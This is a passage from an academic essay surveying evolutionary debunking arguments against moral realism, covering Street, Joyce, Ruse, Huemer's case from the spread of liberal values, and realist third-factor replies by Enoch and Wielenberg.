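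How much luck we would need depends on how many moral views were possible. If morality consisted of twenty yes-or-no questions, and selection was as likely to give us the wrong answer to each as the right one, the chance of getting at least fifteen right would be about 2 per cent. But some realists say that many of the alternatives Street has in mind are unintelligible, or would not count as moral views at all. If the meaning of moral words settled twelve of the twenty answers, we would need to get only three of the other eight right, and the chance would rise to about 86 per cent. Hopster (2018), in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, grants that narrowing the possibilities would help the realist, but adds that she has to justify doing so from her own theory, rather than just assume that the views selection favours are among the few possible ones.

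Perhaps we can correct for selection's influence on our values by reflecting on them. Street agrees that reflection has changed our values a great deal, but she argues that we can assess a value only by relying on other values. If selection has contaminated all of them, we are judging contaminated values by other contaminated values. This argument is persuasive if most of our starting values are mistaken. If a good share of them are true, comparing them might expose the false ones, much as comparing the accounts of several honest witnesses can expose a liar. Street's answer about reflection therefore depends on her having already shown that a match between selected values and moral truth would be a coincidence.

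Sharon Street thinks it is far-fetched that most of our values are mistaken, so she rejects realism. If truths about value depend on our attitudes, then selection helped shape those truths by shaping our attitudes, and we don't need luck to explain why the two match.

### Joyce's pill and Ruse's termites

Street's argument is about what we value, whereas the philosopher Richard Joyce asks why we make moral judgements at all. Joyce thinks moral judgement evolved to protect cooperation against short-term temptation (Levy and Levy 2020, *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*). The benefits of cooperating are often distant, while the benefits of cheating are immediate. Someone who thinks cheating is forbidden is more likely to resist than someone who only calculates that it will harm her later. To illustrate how weak such calculations can be, Parra Leal (2021), in *Two versions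 of the evolutionary debunking arguments*, gives the example of people who know that sugar is bad for them but drink soda anyway.

Joyce compares moral beliefs to a belief caused by a pill. If you discovered that you believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo only because you once took a pill that causes this belief, you would no longer have any grounds for it, even though Napoleon did lose. Joyce argues that the evolutionary explanation of our moral beliefs should undermine them in the same way, because moral facts play no part in it. He doesn't claim to have shown that there are no moral facts.

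The Humanist's *Does Evolution Undercut Moral Knowledge?*, a summary of a doctoral dissertation, argues that Joyce's challenge is more serious than Street's. A realist can answer Street by looking for judgements that selection did not influence, but every moral judgement uses the capacity that Joyce describes. However, people can use a capacity for more than its original function. They presumably did not evolve the ability to reason about quantities in order to prove theorems, yet many of their theorems are true.

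Hopster separates two arguments in a 1986 essay by Michael Ruse, a philosopher of biology. In the first, Ruse imagines two worlds that are identical except that only one contains an objective morality. People in both would think and act in the same ways, so he concludes that objective morality is redundant. He thinks selection gave us the illusion that morality is objective because we obey its norms more readily if we believe it is.

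Ruse's other argument is that we might have evolved to miss the moral truth completely. Perhaps we ought to hate our neighbours, but evolution has led us to think we should love them. In 1985 he wrote an essay on whether extraterrestrials would share our morality, and in 1986 he used termites to show how different a morality might be. When termites moult, they lose parasites they need for digestion, which they replace by eating one another's faeces. If we had evolved in a similar way, Ruse wrote, our highest ethical imperatives "would have been very strange indeed".

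### Contingency and function

Ruse's termite argument depends on the claim that we could easily have evolved different values. Evidence of convergence, such as a finding that intelligent social species nearly always come to value kindness and fair dealing, would weaken that claim.

The arguments about the pill and the two worlds say that we would hold our moral beliefs whether or not they were true, because the beliefs are useful either way. Convergence does not weaken this claim and may even support it, since moral truth is not needed to explain a norm that selection reliably produces. Meeting extraterrestrials who repaid favours and cared for their sick would answer the termite argument, which says that a species with a different evolutionary history would have a different morality. It would not answer Joyce, because selection might have given the extraterrestrials their moral beliefs whether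 or not those beliefs were true.

We have little evidence about how easily a moral species could have evolved other values. The biologist Jeffrey Schloss, whose work Hopster discusses, thinks that only a species much like ours could have a moral sense. The conditions he lists include long lives, low fertility, dependent infants, lasting pair bonds, group hunting and walking upright. In his view, moral termites may be as impossible for biology as "a square circle is for geometry". Only one species on Earth has evolved a capacity for moral judgement, which suggests that it is hard to evolve. But we can't tell from a single case which features of that species were necessary, and surveys of human societies add no further cases.

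Philosophers disagree about whether Street's argument depends on the claim that other values could have evolved. Parra Leal treats it as an argument from contingency, presumably because Street imagines people who evolved like lions. Hopster points out that Street doesn't need contingency, and he seems to be right. She uses the lions to show that selection influences values. Even if no other values could have evolved, she could still ask why the only values that could evolve are also the true ones. Similarly, if every current in the Atlantic led to the same island, a drifting sailor would be sure to land there but would need another reason to think it was Bermuda.

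### Safety and sensitivity

Philosophers use two tests to specify what might be wrong with a belief that happens to be true. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, and it is sensitive if the person would not hold it if it were false. For example, suppose a museum's heating keeps the air at 20 degrees, and its thermometer is stuck at 20. A visitor who trusts the thermometer has a true and safe belief about the temperature, because neither the air nor the reading could easily have been different. But her belief is not sensitive, because she would still have thought the air was at 20 degrees if it had been at 15.

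| Argument | Main claim | What it threatens | Effect of convergence between species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruse's termites | We could easily have evolved other values | Safety | Weakens the argument |
| Ruse's two worlds and Joyce's pill | We would hold these beliefs whether or not they were true | Sensitivity | Leaves it standing or supports it |
| Street's dilemma | A match between our values and independent truths would be a coincidence | Neither directly | Leaves the match unexplained |

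Many philosophers, though not all, think that we can know something only if our belief in it is safe. To apply the safety test, we need to know which alternatives could easily have happened. Hopster suggests that these are the outcomes that might readily evolve if we could rerun the history of life.

The sensitivity test is harder to apply to morality because realists usually think the most basic moral truths could not have been false. If needless cruelty is necessarily wrong, asking what we would believe if it were not wrong is like asking what we would believe if seven were not prime. The standard theory of such conditionals treats any statement with an impossible "if" clause as trivially true, so the belief would pass the test whatever its cause.

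The Humanist's summary acknowledges this difficulty but replies that most moral beliefs concern contingent matters, such as how to treat distant strangers or share out risks. A realist can answer that these beliefs combine contingent facts with moral principles that are not contingent. We can often learn the facts in ordinary ways, and the sensitivity test still gives no reason to doubt the principles.

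In *Modal Security* (2021), Justin Clarke-Doane and Dan Baras argue that evidence can undermine a belief without showing that it is false only if it gives us reason to doubt that the belief is safe or sensitive. If basic moral truths are necessary, evolution gives us no reason to doubt that our beliefs in them are sensitive. Whether those beliefs are safe then depends on how easily we could have had different ones, and an evolutionary explanation that made them almost inevitable would count in their favour.

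Convergence could therefore help a realist defend her moral beliefs even if it is not evidence for them, but only if those beliefs are true. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees would give the same reading just as dependably if the museum were kept at 25, and every visitor who trusted it would be wrong about the temperature.

These two tests also probably do not cover every way of undermining a belief. A pill could make people believe that 2⁶¹ − 1 is prime, which is necessarily true. The pill's makers might have chosen that number because they liked the look of it, and would never have chosen another. The belief would then pass both tests, yet someone who learned that she had it because of the pill should surely stop relying on the belief until she had checked the number. Clarke-Doane and Baras could reply that learning about the pill gives her reason to doubt that the number is prime, and therefore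 to doubt that her belief is safe. But debunkers could then make the same argument about evolution and moral beliefs.

### Combining Street and Ruse

Hopster argues that debunkers do best to combine Street's and Ruse's claims, because they can then use contingency to defend Street against a popular objection. The objection is that selection favours beliefs that promote something good, such as survival, so many of them are likely to be true. Hopster replies that creatures can survive by being kind, but also by cheating, stealing and free-riding. If evolution could easily have led us to approve of the latter, the goodness of survival does not guarantee that our actual moral beliefs are true.

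Street's argument can also help Ruse. A realist might respond to the termite example by following Schloss and saying that evolution could not have produced a moral species with very different values. This response implies that evolutionary forces have strongly constrained what we value, which is roughly the first premise of Street's dilemma.

This works well against two opponents who each give one of the answers, but less well against a realist who gives both. She can accept that evolution tightly constrains moral beliefs and add that it does so through something good. The debunker can no longer object that we might easily have evolved to approve of cheating, because that objection depends on the contingency he gave up in replying to Schloss. He could still ask how she knows that this thing is good, but contingency does not help him press that question.

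### Whether natural selection is the cause

All these arguments assume that selection explains our moral beliefs or our capacity to form them. Levy and Levy think evolutionary science only weakly supports this assumption. They begin with Joyce's idea that we needed moral judgement to resist temptation. People who must store food before winter face temptations too, and might have benefited just as much from a firm sense that they had reason to prepare. If so, we may have evolved a general capacity to think about reasons, and Joyce's argument would threaten beliefs about prudence and evidence as well as moral ones. Joyce wants to avoid this because his own argument relies on evidence.

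Joyce also relies on the psychologist Elliot Turiel's finding that American children of about three can distinguish moral rules from conventions. They think a rule against harming people is binding whatever a teacher says, but that a classroom rule is not. Later research made the distinction look less innate. In one study, Indians moralised matters of food, clothing and sex that Americans regarded as conventional. In another, people tended to think that whether whipping and even slavery were acceptable depended on what the authorities permitted. Some studies found that children acquired the distinction only in their late teens.

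Brain imaging has not revealed a separate moral faculty either. One team compared judgements about harm, dishonesty and disgusting acts, and found no brain area active in all judgements of wrongness and only in those. Levy and Levy admit that this is not decisive, since selection could have adapted existing mechanisms for a new purpose.

Against Street, they argue that most scientists and philosophers who work on the question consider culture the main influence on moral norms. Attitudes to slavery and to the position of women have changed within a few centuries, which is much too fast for genetic evolution. The biological models are also less helpful to her than they seem. Kin selection, for example, favours helping a relative only when

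*rB* > *C*

where *r* measures how closely the two are related, *B* is the benefit to the relative and *C* is the loss to the helper, both in terms of reproduction. Full siblings have an *r* of 1/2, so selection would oppose a sacrifice that cost the helper two offspring and gained her brother three. The theory therefore does not simply predict a belief that one should help one's family. As with the models of the division game, it also explains behaviour and not beliefs.

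Levy and Levy find little evidence that specific moral norms are universal. Nearly all societies prohibit incest, but they disagree about which relatives are off limits. They differ just as much about whom their limits on violence protect. When researchers had people in many societies divide money in experimental games, the offers varied considerably. Any norm that societies do share may be too vague to need an evolutionary explanation. Intelligent people everywhere might work out "Do not harm others indiscriminately" for themselves, as they work out that it helps to cover one's head in the sun.

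These findings are a problem for realists too. If moral norms differ too much to be products of natural selection, they probably also differ too much to be good evidence that people everywhere have recognised the same truths. The comparison with covering one's head is more promising, because it suggests that people can converge by solving a problem intelligently, without any selection for the solution. But in that case they have discovered that the sun is hot, and realists still have to show that arriving at a rule against indiscriminate harm involves discovering anything moral.

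Debunkers can also rely on a weaker premise. Street says that other causes of our values would raise a similar dilemma. Koon's version of the argument, in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking* (2021), needs only two evolved dispositions, one to think that other people's lives matter and one to think that we should sometimes act against our own wishes and interests. Koon argues that if we have lost our justification for both beliefs, no ethical theory worth having can survive.

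However, debunkers have a harder time appealing to culture than to selection. Levy and Levy point out that people who learn from others may pay attention to evidence and consistency, and that social learning has helped us discover truths in science and mathematics. A debunker who appeals to culture has to show that social learning works differently in morality.

### Whether the argument proves too much

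Even if selection explains our moral beliefs, it may not undermine them. Vavova argues in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* that anyone who argues that it does must choose between two principles, neither of which supports the conclusion they want.

According to the first principle, we may keep a belief only if we have good reason to think it true. Realists will say they have excellent reasons, since pain is plainly bad and we evolved to avoid it. Street replies that this begs the question, because evolution would have made us think pain is bad whether or not it is. A good reason must therefore be independent of the beliefs under suspicion. But we could not meet this standard for our senses. We can check our eyes against our ears, but if we set aside everything we have learned through our senses, we have nothing to check them with. We would also have to set aside the evidence for evolution.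 The principle therefore leads to scepticism about nearly everything, without relying on any facts about natural selection.

On the second principle, we must give up a belief if we have good reason to think it is mistaken. Vavova accepts this principle, but it requires the debunker to give evidence that our moral beliefs are mistaken. It is not enough to show that selection favoured them for their contribution to fitness, because it favoured our eyesight for the same reason, and our eyesight is fairly reliable. The debunker also has to show that true moral beliefs differ from adaptive ones. We think they do partly because we hold particular moral beliefs. For instance, we believe that racism is wrong, but according to some evolutionary explanations, distrust of people who look different was adaptive. If we have to set aside every moral belief, we can't say that this distrust was a mistake,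 and for all we know, morality might consist in leaving as many descendants as possible.

*The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, a later paper by Vavova, poses a dilemma for debunkers. If we can rely on some moral beliefs, we might find that evolution has misled us about others, but we can use the beliefs we trust to correct those errors. If we can't rely on any, we can have no evidence that evolution has misled us. Either way, we should not give up all our moral beliefs. Vavova claims to show only that evolution gives us no reason to think we are hopelessly mistaken about morality, not that our moral beliefs are reliable.

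She also argues that antirealists face the same challenge if they think morality is about more than fitness, as nearly everyone does. If she is right, debunkers can't use this challenge simply as a reason to give up realism. Street would probably answer that antirealists can at least explain why our values tend to match the truths about value, since they think those truths depend on our values.

Koon replies that we can have reason to distrust a source of beliefs without knowing anything about its subject. In his example, a physicist gives Pete a clicking box and tells him it detects "morphic resonance fields", which Pete has never heard of. Pete then learns that a manufacturer built the box as a metronome and discarded it because it could not keep time. He should stop believing that it detects these fields, although he has no idea what they are or whether they exist. Koon explains that things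 made or selected for one purpose are useless for most others. A heart, for example, pumps blood well but can't do arithmetic. If our moral sense evolved to promote cooperation, we should not expect it to detect independent moral truths.

The example shows that a device's history can give us reason to distrust it. But Pete trusted the box only because of what the physicist told him, and he has now learned that the physicist was wrong. Most people who think cruelty is wrong are not relying on anyone's account of where their moral sense came from. Koon's generalisation also assumes that promoting cooperation and finding moral truths are unrelated tasks. He says we think they are related only because of our moral intuitions, which are under suspicion. A naturalist such as Sterelny would not accept that, but Koon explicitly leaves such views aside.

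The dispute is therefore about whether we may use a suspect faculty to defend itself. Koon makes a good case that we sometimes may not. If a man learns that he may have taken a drug that makes half its users hallucinate geese, he can't treat seeing geese in a field as evidence that they are real. Koon avoids general scepticism by requiring independent support only when we have independent evidence that a faculty is unreliable. We have no such evidence about our senses, which evolved to represent our surroundings accurately. But he admits that not all philosophers accept this requirement and that his argument largely depends on it.

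Koon also accepts that we can restore trust in a suspect faculty by checking it against another. Natural selection did not give us the ability to read, for example, but we can write a message, ask a friend to read it aloud and hear whether she got it right. But he thinks we have no comparable way to check moral beliefs, because we can't verify them by observation.

Agreement between human societies can't provide the independent check a realist might hope for, because those societies all use the same moral faculty. Koon illustrates the problem with an imaginary alien species whose members feel a strong duty to stay out of certain regions of their planet. Visiting scientists conclude that the regions were once radioactive enough to damage the aliens' eggs and sperm, and that selection therefore favoured individuals who avoided them. The radiation is long gone, but the aliens still share the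 feeling, and their philosophers have built rival ethical theories around it. If the aliens learned what the scientists had found, they could not restore their confidence in the duty by confirming that they all felt it.

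## Whether the spread of liberal values escapes the evolutionary explanation

Realists who argue from convergence need agreement on norms that natural selection does not predict. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Michael Huemer (2016) argues that societies have been converging on liberal values for centuries, that neither genes nor arbitrary cultural change can explain this, and that the best explanation is that liberalism is objectively correct.

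### Huemer's evidence

Liberals, in Huemer's sense, regard all persons as moral equals, respect the dignity of the individual, and oppose gratuitous coercion and violence. He thinks nearly every ethicist today is a liberal by this standard, although most people in the past were not. He also thinks these three commitments fit together, unlike those of "schliberalism", a creed he invents whose followers believe that fetuses have rights, that pleasure is good and that we may break promises. Chance could more easily explain a drift towards such unrelated views than a shift on many issues towards one coherent outlook.

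Huemer's evidence covers war, punishment, slavery and government. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Medieval authorities could execute people for gossip or for stealing cabbages, and sometimes boiled or sawed them to death. Over the past two centuries, every country has made slavery illegal. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, but about half were by the time Huemer wrote, and he thought democracy looked "poised to take over the globe".

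Some of these figures measure behavior rather than values, but Huemer argues that values have changed too. In 1804 US Vice President Aaron Burr killed Alexander Hamilton in a duel over disparaging remarks. Such a duel would be unthinkable for a respected politician now.

Huemer accepts that genes and culture explain many moral beliefs and that perhaps only a few amount to knowledge. But a debunker who wants to show that we have no moral knowledge has to explain away every moral belief, including the liberal ones.

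### Whether genes could explain it

Huemer presents a trilemma for anyone who thinks that our particular moral values are biological adaptations. If liberal values increase reproductive success, it is strange that they spread only in the last few centuries, after some two hundred thousand years of human life. If they do not increase it, selection may explain the illiberal values of the past but not today's liberal ones. Huemer would welcome that result, because it discredits only the values he rejects. If liberal values became adaptive only recently, they spread much too fast for differences in birth rates to explain. Racial segregation was law in the American South until the 1960s, and within fifty years a politician who proposed restoring it would have ended his career.

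The same genes can have different effects in different conditions, so perhaps people evolved to become more liberal when they are prosperous and secure. Huemer sees no reason why selection would have favoured this. He adds that aristocrats were prosperous and secure but oppressed everyone else, and that our ancestors never lived in rich societies, so could not have adapted to them.

In *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, Cofnas (2019) describes a version of this idea from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell that avoids some of these problems. For our distant ancestors, a neighbouring group might bring disease or compete for food, but it might also offer trade or mates. People who turned hostile only when they saw signs of danger could have done better than people who were always hostile. This flexibility could have evolved before there were any rich societies, and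 it would make people more inclusive once disease and violence became rare. Cofnas objects that this can't explain why the treatment of women improved, since men's oppression of women didn't come from seeing them as a dangerous foreign group.

The trilemma works against people who think selection fixed our values in detail, but few debunkers think that. Street, for example, claims only that selection gave us basic inclinations, which culture and reflection then developed. Huemer therefore also has to show that culture could not have produced the trend without the influence of moral truth.

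### Reformers and scientists

Huemer compares the history of ethics with that of science. People used to disagree widely about where the Earth came from, and in one ancient Egyptian account it was the child of Sky and Moisture. Astronomers in Egypt, Japan and Venezuela now agree that it formed about 4.5 billion years ago from the nebula around the young Sun. He thinks we should expect early disagreement followed by slow convergence wherever there are facts and people have some imperfect way of discovering them.

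Huemer thinks people discover moral facts with the same general capacity for reasoning that they use in mathematics, but emotion and upbringing often mislead them. Some people are a little less biased than their contemporaries and recognize a little more of the truth. John Locke, for instance, argued for religious toleration but would not extend it to atheists. Huemer thinks such reformers tend to win because they argue better than their opponents and are more likely to be writers, professors or leaders. No one has to discover the whole truth alone, because once society has accepted one reform, others can propose the next.

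Influential people can spread mistaken values by the same process. Huemer quotes Nietzsche and Zola praising war, and Aristotle defending wars to capture slaves. To show that reformers have been reliable as well as influential, Huemer would have to say which of them were right, and he judges that by the liberal values he is defending. As Hassan argued against Smith, people who disagree about morality also lack the agreed methods that scientists have for testing their hypotheses.

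Huemer accepts that moral facts may have no causal effects, so he has to say how the injustice of slavery could explain its abolition. He answers that we can explain an event by showing that it was predictable. Moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time, and slavery is seriously unjust, so people would probably come to recognize its injustice. People also tend to abolish what they regard as seriously unjust, so abolition was probable.

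But we could make the same prediction from the premises that moral beliefs tend to become more liberal and that slavery is illiberal. Saying that moral beliefs are becoming more accurate adds nothing unless we have some other reason to think they are. Huemer points out that mathematical facts do not cause anything either, and yet we know some of them. This suggests that we could know moral facts that have no effects, but it does not show that we do, or that such knowledge explains the liberal trend.

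### Connected histories

Huemer asks whether it could be a coincidence that slavery, torture, war and the exclusion of women all lost favour in the same period. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, answers that these changes were connected. Slavery often involved racism, so opposition to one encouraged opposition to the other, and the American campaigns for racial and sexual equality influenced each other through their appeals to rights.

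Countries influenced one another as well. The American Revolution set a precedent for the French, India's independence movement inspired others, and governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights at the United Nations in 1948. This is Galton's problem again, but here it affects both issues and societies. Huemer lists nine issues on which attitudes have become more liberal. If the average correlation between them were 0.5, they would count as about 1.8 independent cases.

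These connections explain why the changes happened together, but not why they were liberal. To explain their liberal direction, Hopster points to conditions that many societies came to share, including greater wealth, better health care and an industrial economy. Global trade brought people of different ethnic groups into regular contact, and norms of equal respect may have helped them cooperate. Europe's experience of Nazi rule also gave people a strong reason to reject racism and political violence.

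Reasoning played a part too, as when people realised that insiders and outsiders don't differ in any morally relevant way. Huemer thinks this realisation must come from moral intuition, and that an antirealist can't explain it.

Hopster thinks the spread of liberal values can come from a demand for consistency. In an example he takes from Victor Kumar, a dog owner condemns dog fighting but eats meat from factory farms. A vegetarian friend asks her what the difference is, and if she can't find one, she will feel pressure to change one of her views. Cognitive scientists have found that people often revise their beliefs when they notice an inconsistency. They can do this without perceiving an independent moral truth.

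However, people can resolve an inconsistency by changing either view. The dog owner could stop condemning dog fighting, and a society that gives rights only to men could take those rights away from men. Hopster admits that demands for consistency have sometimes made societies less inclusive. He relies on the lessons of history and on changing conditions to explain why recent changes have mostly made societies more inclusive, but this is the least developed part of his explanation.

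Hopster also argues that antirealists can explain periods of regress, such as Nazi rule in Germany, more easily than realists, who can say little except that the Nazis were badly biased. This advantage is doubtful, because if antirealism fits any course history might have taken, it did not predict the actual one. The specific claims about trade, industry and war have some predictive value, but a realist could accept them too.

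### Why slavery ended when it did

The abolition of slavery is a good test of these explanations because people had argued that slavery was wrong long before the abolitionist movement became powerful. If recognising a moral truth brought about abolition, we would expect the early arguments to have had more effect. Hopster relies on the philosopher Nigel Pleasants, who argued in 2010 that abolitionists could succeed only once wage labour offered a competitive alternative. Before that, even people who disliked slavery found it hard to imagine an economy without forced labour.

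Huemer thought it speculative to say that slavery did not suit industrial economies. He also thought this explanation would leave too much to coincidence, since women's suffrage and the abolition of torture would need explanations of their own. Pleasants's historical work makes the idea somewhat less speculative, and the connections between the movements reduce the coincidence.

A realist could accept that wage labour was necessary for abolition. People who depended on slavery had a strong motive to ignore the arguments against it, and this motive weakened once there was an alternative. On this view, economic change explains when slavery ended, and moral insight explains why people turned against it once they no longer depended on it. This reply is reasonable, but it predicts the same sequence of events as Hopster's explanation, with early arguments, a long delay, and abolition after the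 economy had changed. To decide between them, we would need cases where moral argument and economic change did not occur together, such as a society that gave up slavery while it still depended on it. Neither Huemer nor Hopster compares such cases.

### Self-interest and empathy

Cofnas argues that the changes went in a liberal direction because most people in any steep hierarchy are near the bottom. They do not want to be robbed or beaten, and they demand better treatment when they have a chance of getting it. They would want equality and protection from violence for themselves whether or not liberalism is true.

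He thinks something similar happened long before recorded history. Drawing on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, he suggests that our early ancestors lived under dominant males, as chimpanzees do, until the other men banded together against them. No nomadic foragers on record allow one man to give orders to another, and all have strict rules for sharing food. When people took up farming, their communities grew too large for everyone to watch the powerful. Hierarchies returned, and hierarchical societies with armies destroyed or absorbed the foragers around them.

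If this history is correct, the spread of liberal values is partly a return to older ones, and Huemer's trilemma is weaker because it rests on the premise that liberal values are recent. But foragers' liberalism covered mainly the men of their own group, and they could be merciless to outsiders. In one survey that Cofnas cites, war caused between 8 and 59 per cent of male deaths, depending on the society.

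Cofnas also doubts that the fall in murder rates reflects a change in values. The American murder rate has halved since the 1990s. Americans have better policing now, but nobody would say that they disapprove of murder more strongly. Similarly, about 13 per cent of the skeletons of pre-Columbian Native American hunter-gatherers show signs of violent injury, compared with under 3 per cent of those of Incas, Aztecs and Maya, who lived under states. Even people who fight constantly may want peace. A warrior of the Yanomamö, an Amazonian people known for their violence, told an anthropologist that his people were tired of killing but could not trust their enemies.

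This is a strong reply to the figures on murder but a weaker one to those on torture and execution, because states that had become good at keeping order could have continued to boil criminals. Cofnas suggests that people who rarely see violence become more sensitive to it and so reject cruel punishments, though he admits this is hard to test directly.

Self-interest also can't explain why people with power sometimes side with those who have none. In 1780 an enslaved woman later known as Elizabeth Freeman heard a public reading of the new Massachusetts constitution, which declared that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. Cofnas argues that if the revolutionaries had been responding to a moral truth about equality, they would not have left out slaves. They wanted better treatment for themselves, and so did she. Self-interest explains why she went to court but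 not why the court agreed with her. Cofnas presumes that the state's abolitionist movement had made the court receptive, but many abolitionists had nothing to gain either.

Cofnas appeals to empathy to explain such people. Harriet Beecher Stowe wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin* to awaken sympathy for slaves, and abolitionists handed out drawings of the conditions on slave ships. Some realists think empathy is a way of perceiving moral facts. Cofnas replies that biologists can explain it by the benefits of helping relatives and people who may return the help, and that realists therefore must show why it would also track moral truth. A realist who already trusts her moral beliefs could answer, as Vavova does, that an evolutionary origin alone does not show that empathy misleads us. But Huemer wants to use the liberal trend as evidence for realism, so he needs some reason to think that empathy, or whatever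 else drove the trend, leads people to the truth.

Cofnas concludes that realism and antirealism both predict convergence on liberal values, so convergence alone supports neither. In his doctoral thesis, he acknowledges that all naturalistic theories of morality, including his own, are speculative accounts of how our beliefs could have arisen. He thinks they still undermine realism because they make moral facts unnecessary. How much they weaken Huemer's argument depends on how likely they are to be right. Self-interest is at least known to be common, unlike the ability to intuit moral facts that have no effects.

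### Moral truth as enlightened self-interest

Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, agrees that Cofnas has defeated the argument from convergence to robust realism. But he thinks the same history supports what he calls enlightened self-interest realism, the view that moral truths are truths about how people can best achieve their own ends, whatever those are. Thomas Hobbes held a view of this kind. On this theory, if people's long-term interests lead them to liberal values, those interests also lead them to moral truth.

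Arvan's definition of "realism" is broader than the one given at the start. If moral truths depend on what people want, they are not independent of our attitudes, so his view is antirealist in the sense used here. He knows that many philosophers define realism more narrowly and argues that they should not.

Theories of this kind differ over why self-interest favours liberal values. According to David Gauthier, markets make many scarce goods more plentiful but also harm other people, for example through pollution. A sensible person would accept some rules to limit this harm, and other people will freely accept only rules that treat everyone fairly. Arvan's own theory starts from the fact that we do not know what our future selves will want or need. Since people who cheat or steal often ruin their lives, he thinks it is prudent to avoid the risk and treat others fairly.

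Arvan thinks historians could test such theories by studying how societies became liberal. If the theories are right, oppressed people should resist, their resistance should make oppression bad for their oppressors, and the oppressors should eventually give way. He adds that robust realism makes no comparable predictions. That is a little unfair to Huemer, whose explanation implies that unusually rational and unbiased people should have led the reforms, including some who gained nothing from them. Hopster argues that history counts against this, since groups demanding their due usually brought about moral change, rather than individual thinkers.

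A more serious problem is that oppression sometimes serves the oppressor's interests. Arvan admits that some kings and slaveholders may have benefited from illiberal systems throughout their lives, and that this raises the question of whether moral norms apply to everyone in all circumstances. Replying that oppression fails over several generations does not help much, because a slaveholder can die rich before that happens. If moral truths are truths about how he can best achieve his own ends, it is hard to say that he was wrong to own slaves.

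Someone who thinks there are no moral truths of any kind could accept everything Arvan says about how societies became liberal. They would only have to deny that facts about people's long-term interests are moral facts, just as they could deny that facts about cooperation are.

### Contingent influences

Leffler (2024), in *Contingency, sociality, and moral progress*, adapts Street's dilemma to recent changes in moral opinion by replacing natural selection with a wider class of contingent influences, including social learning, prejudice and loyalty to one's group. Robust realists must then either attribute the truth of our moral beliefs to luck or explain how such influences guide us towards moral facts that have no effects. Leffler thinks no good explanation of moral progress is likely to show how they could. He concludes that robust realists can't account for the moral knowledge they think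 we have.

Leffler compares Huemer's explanation with the kind that social scientists normally give. Suppose countries that trade more come to think better of one another and so fight less. Researchers could measure trade, public opinion and war, and see whether they change in that order. But researchers could not find out when a reformer had grasped a moral fact that has no effects, because neither she nor anyone else could tell grasping it from only seeming to grasp it.

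The first part of the dilemma is less secure. Leffler defines contingent influences as ones that do not reliably connect our attitudes with robust moral facts. Culture obviously shapes moral beliefs, but Huemer would deny that all cultural influence is contingent in this sense, since people can learn good arguments from one another as well as prejudices. The challenge therefore depends mainly on the comparison with social science, where it is persuasive.

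Unlike most debunkers, Leffler assumes that moral progress has happened. His argument therefore favours views that allow for moral knowledge without robust moral facts, such as naturalist realism, over the view that there are no moral truths.

### Whether the trend has held

Huemer took his figures on democracy from a dataset published in 2011, near the end of two decades in which democracy had spread to about as many countries as in the previous two centuries. In 2019 Hopster wrote that some countries had clearly become less committed to liberal values over the previous decade, and that commitment to equality had risen and fallen many times over the millennia. The forecast that democracy would spread worldwide therefore looks premature.

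A few decades of decline in liberal values would not much weaken Huemer's argument against random change. Suppose that liberal values gain ground in a given decade with a probability of 0.8 if moral beliefs track a liberal truth, and 0.5 if values drift at random. If they gained ground in 17 of the last 20 decades and lost it in 3, and we treat the decades as independent, the record favours tracking over drift by about 190 to 1. Each further decade of decline would divide that figure by 2.5. But if self-interest also gives liberal values a 0.8 chance of gaining ground, the record favours neither tracking nor self-interest over the other, however many declines we add.

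We would learn more from the causes of a decline than from its size. If a government ends democracy by jailing its critics and closing newspapers, we learn little about what people would conclude from free discussion. Huemer would have more to explain if people in many countries gave up liberal values after hearing the arguments on both sides. Cofnas's explanation implies that liberal values should weaken when ordinary people lose the power to resist or start to feel threatened by outsiders, so declines that followed such changes would support it. None of these declines would show that liberalism is false, since a true moral view could be unpopular.

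How people treat those who can't demand anything from them would be more informative, because here self-interest and moral truth may lead to different norms. Cofnas's evidence is mixed. When he wrote, the United States spent less than 1 per cent of its federal budget on foreign aid, and in a 2017 survey 57 per cent of likely voters thought this was too much, while only 6 per cent thought it was too little. If foreigners matter as much as compatriots, most voters' views did not reflect this. But people in many countries have become more concerned about animals, which can't protest or vote.

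Self-interest does not explain this concern for animals, but empathy might, since many animals show their suffering in ways that move us. If people came to care just as much about farmed fish, which move hardly anyone, empathy would be a poor explanation and Huemer's realist explanation would look better. An antirealist could still argue, as Hopster does, that people were only trying to treat like cases alike.

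## Whether survival or cooperation can link fitness to moral truth

Robust realists can't say that moral facts caused our moral beliefs, because they think moral facts have no effects. Nor can they say that our beliefs created the facts, since moral truth would then depend on our attitudes. But a belief can match a fact without either causing the other. Bhogal (2022), in *What's the coincidence in debunking?*, gives the example of a friend who tells you she intends to go to a concert the next evening. That evening you believe she is there, and she is. Neither your belief nor her presence caused the other, but her intention explains both, so the match is no coincidence.

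Some realists think that survival, pleasure or cooperation connects moral beliefs with moral facts in a similar way. Philosophers call whatever makes this connection a third factor. *Third factor explanations and disagreement in metaethics* (Klenk 2018) describes the form these replies share, roughly as follows.

1. Selection favoured creatures that valued acts with a certain natural feature, such as acts that help people survive.
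2. This is why we believe that such acts are good.
3. Acts with that feature are in fact good.
4. So our beliefs about these acts tend to be true, although their truth did not cause them.

The third step is the bridge principle. It is a moral claim, so biologists can't establish it by studying how our beliefs evolved.

### Four bridge principles

The best-known version is in Enoch's *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010). He thinks the hardest task for robust realists is to explain why our normative beliefs correlate with independent normative truths, and he offers an explanation "of a pre-established harmony kind". The phrase comes from Leibniz, who held that mind and body never affect each other but agree because God set them up to do so. Enoch relies instead on natural selection and the premise that "survival or reproductive success is at least somewhat good".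 Selection inclined us to value food, safety and healthy children because they help us survive and reproduce, and if survival is good, these things are usually good too.

Enoch claims only a rough match between moral judgments and moral truths. No realist thinks people are infallible about morality, and he suggests that a moderately reliable way of judging could improve as people noticed inconsistencies and drew analogies. He also thinks that if nobody could explain the correlation, robust realism would be less plausible but not refuted.

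Erik Wielenberg's version is about rights. His bridge principle is that any creature with certain fairly sophisticated mental faculties has rights, and only a creature with those faculties can believe that it has rights. Selection gave us the faculties, which enable us to form the belief and also make it true. It follows that anyone who believes she has rights is correct, which is a much closer match between belief and moral truth than Enoch's version provides.

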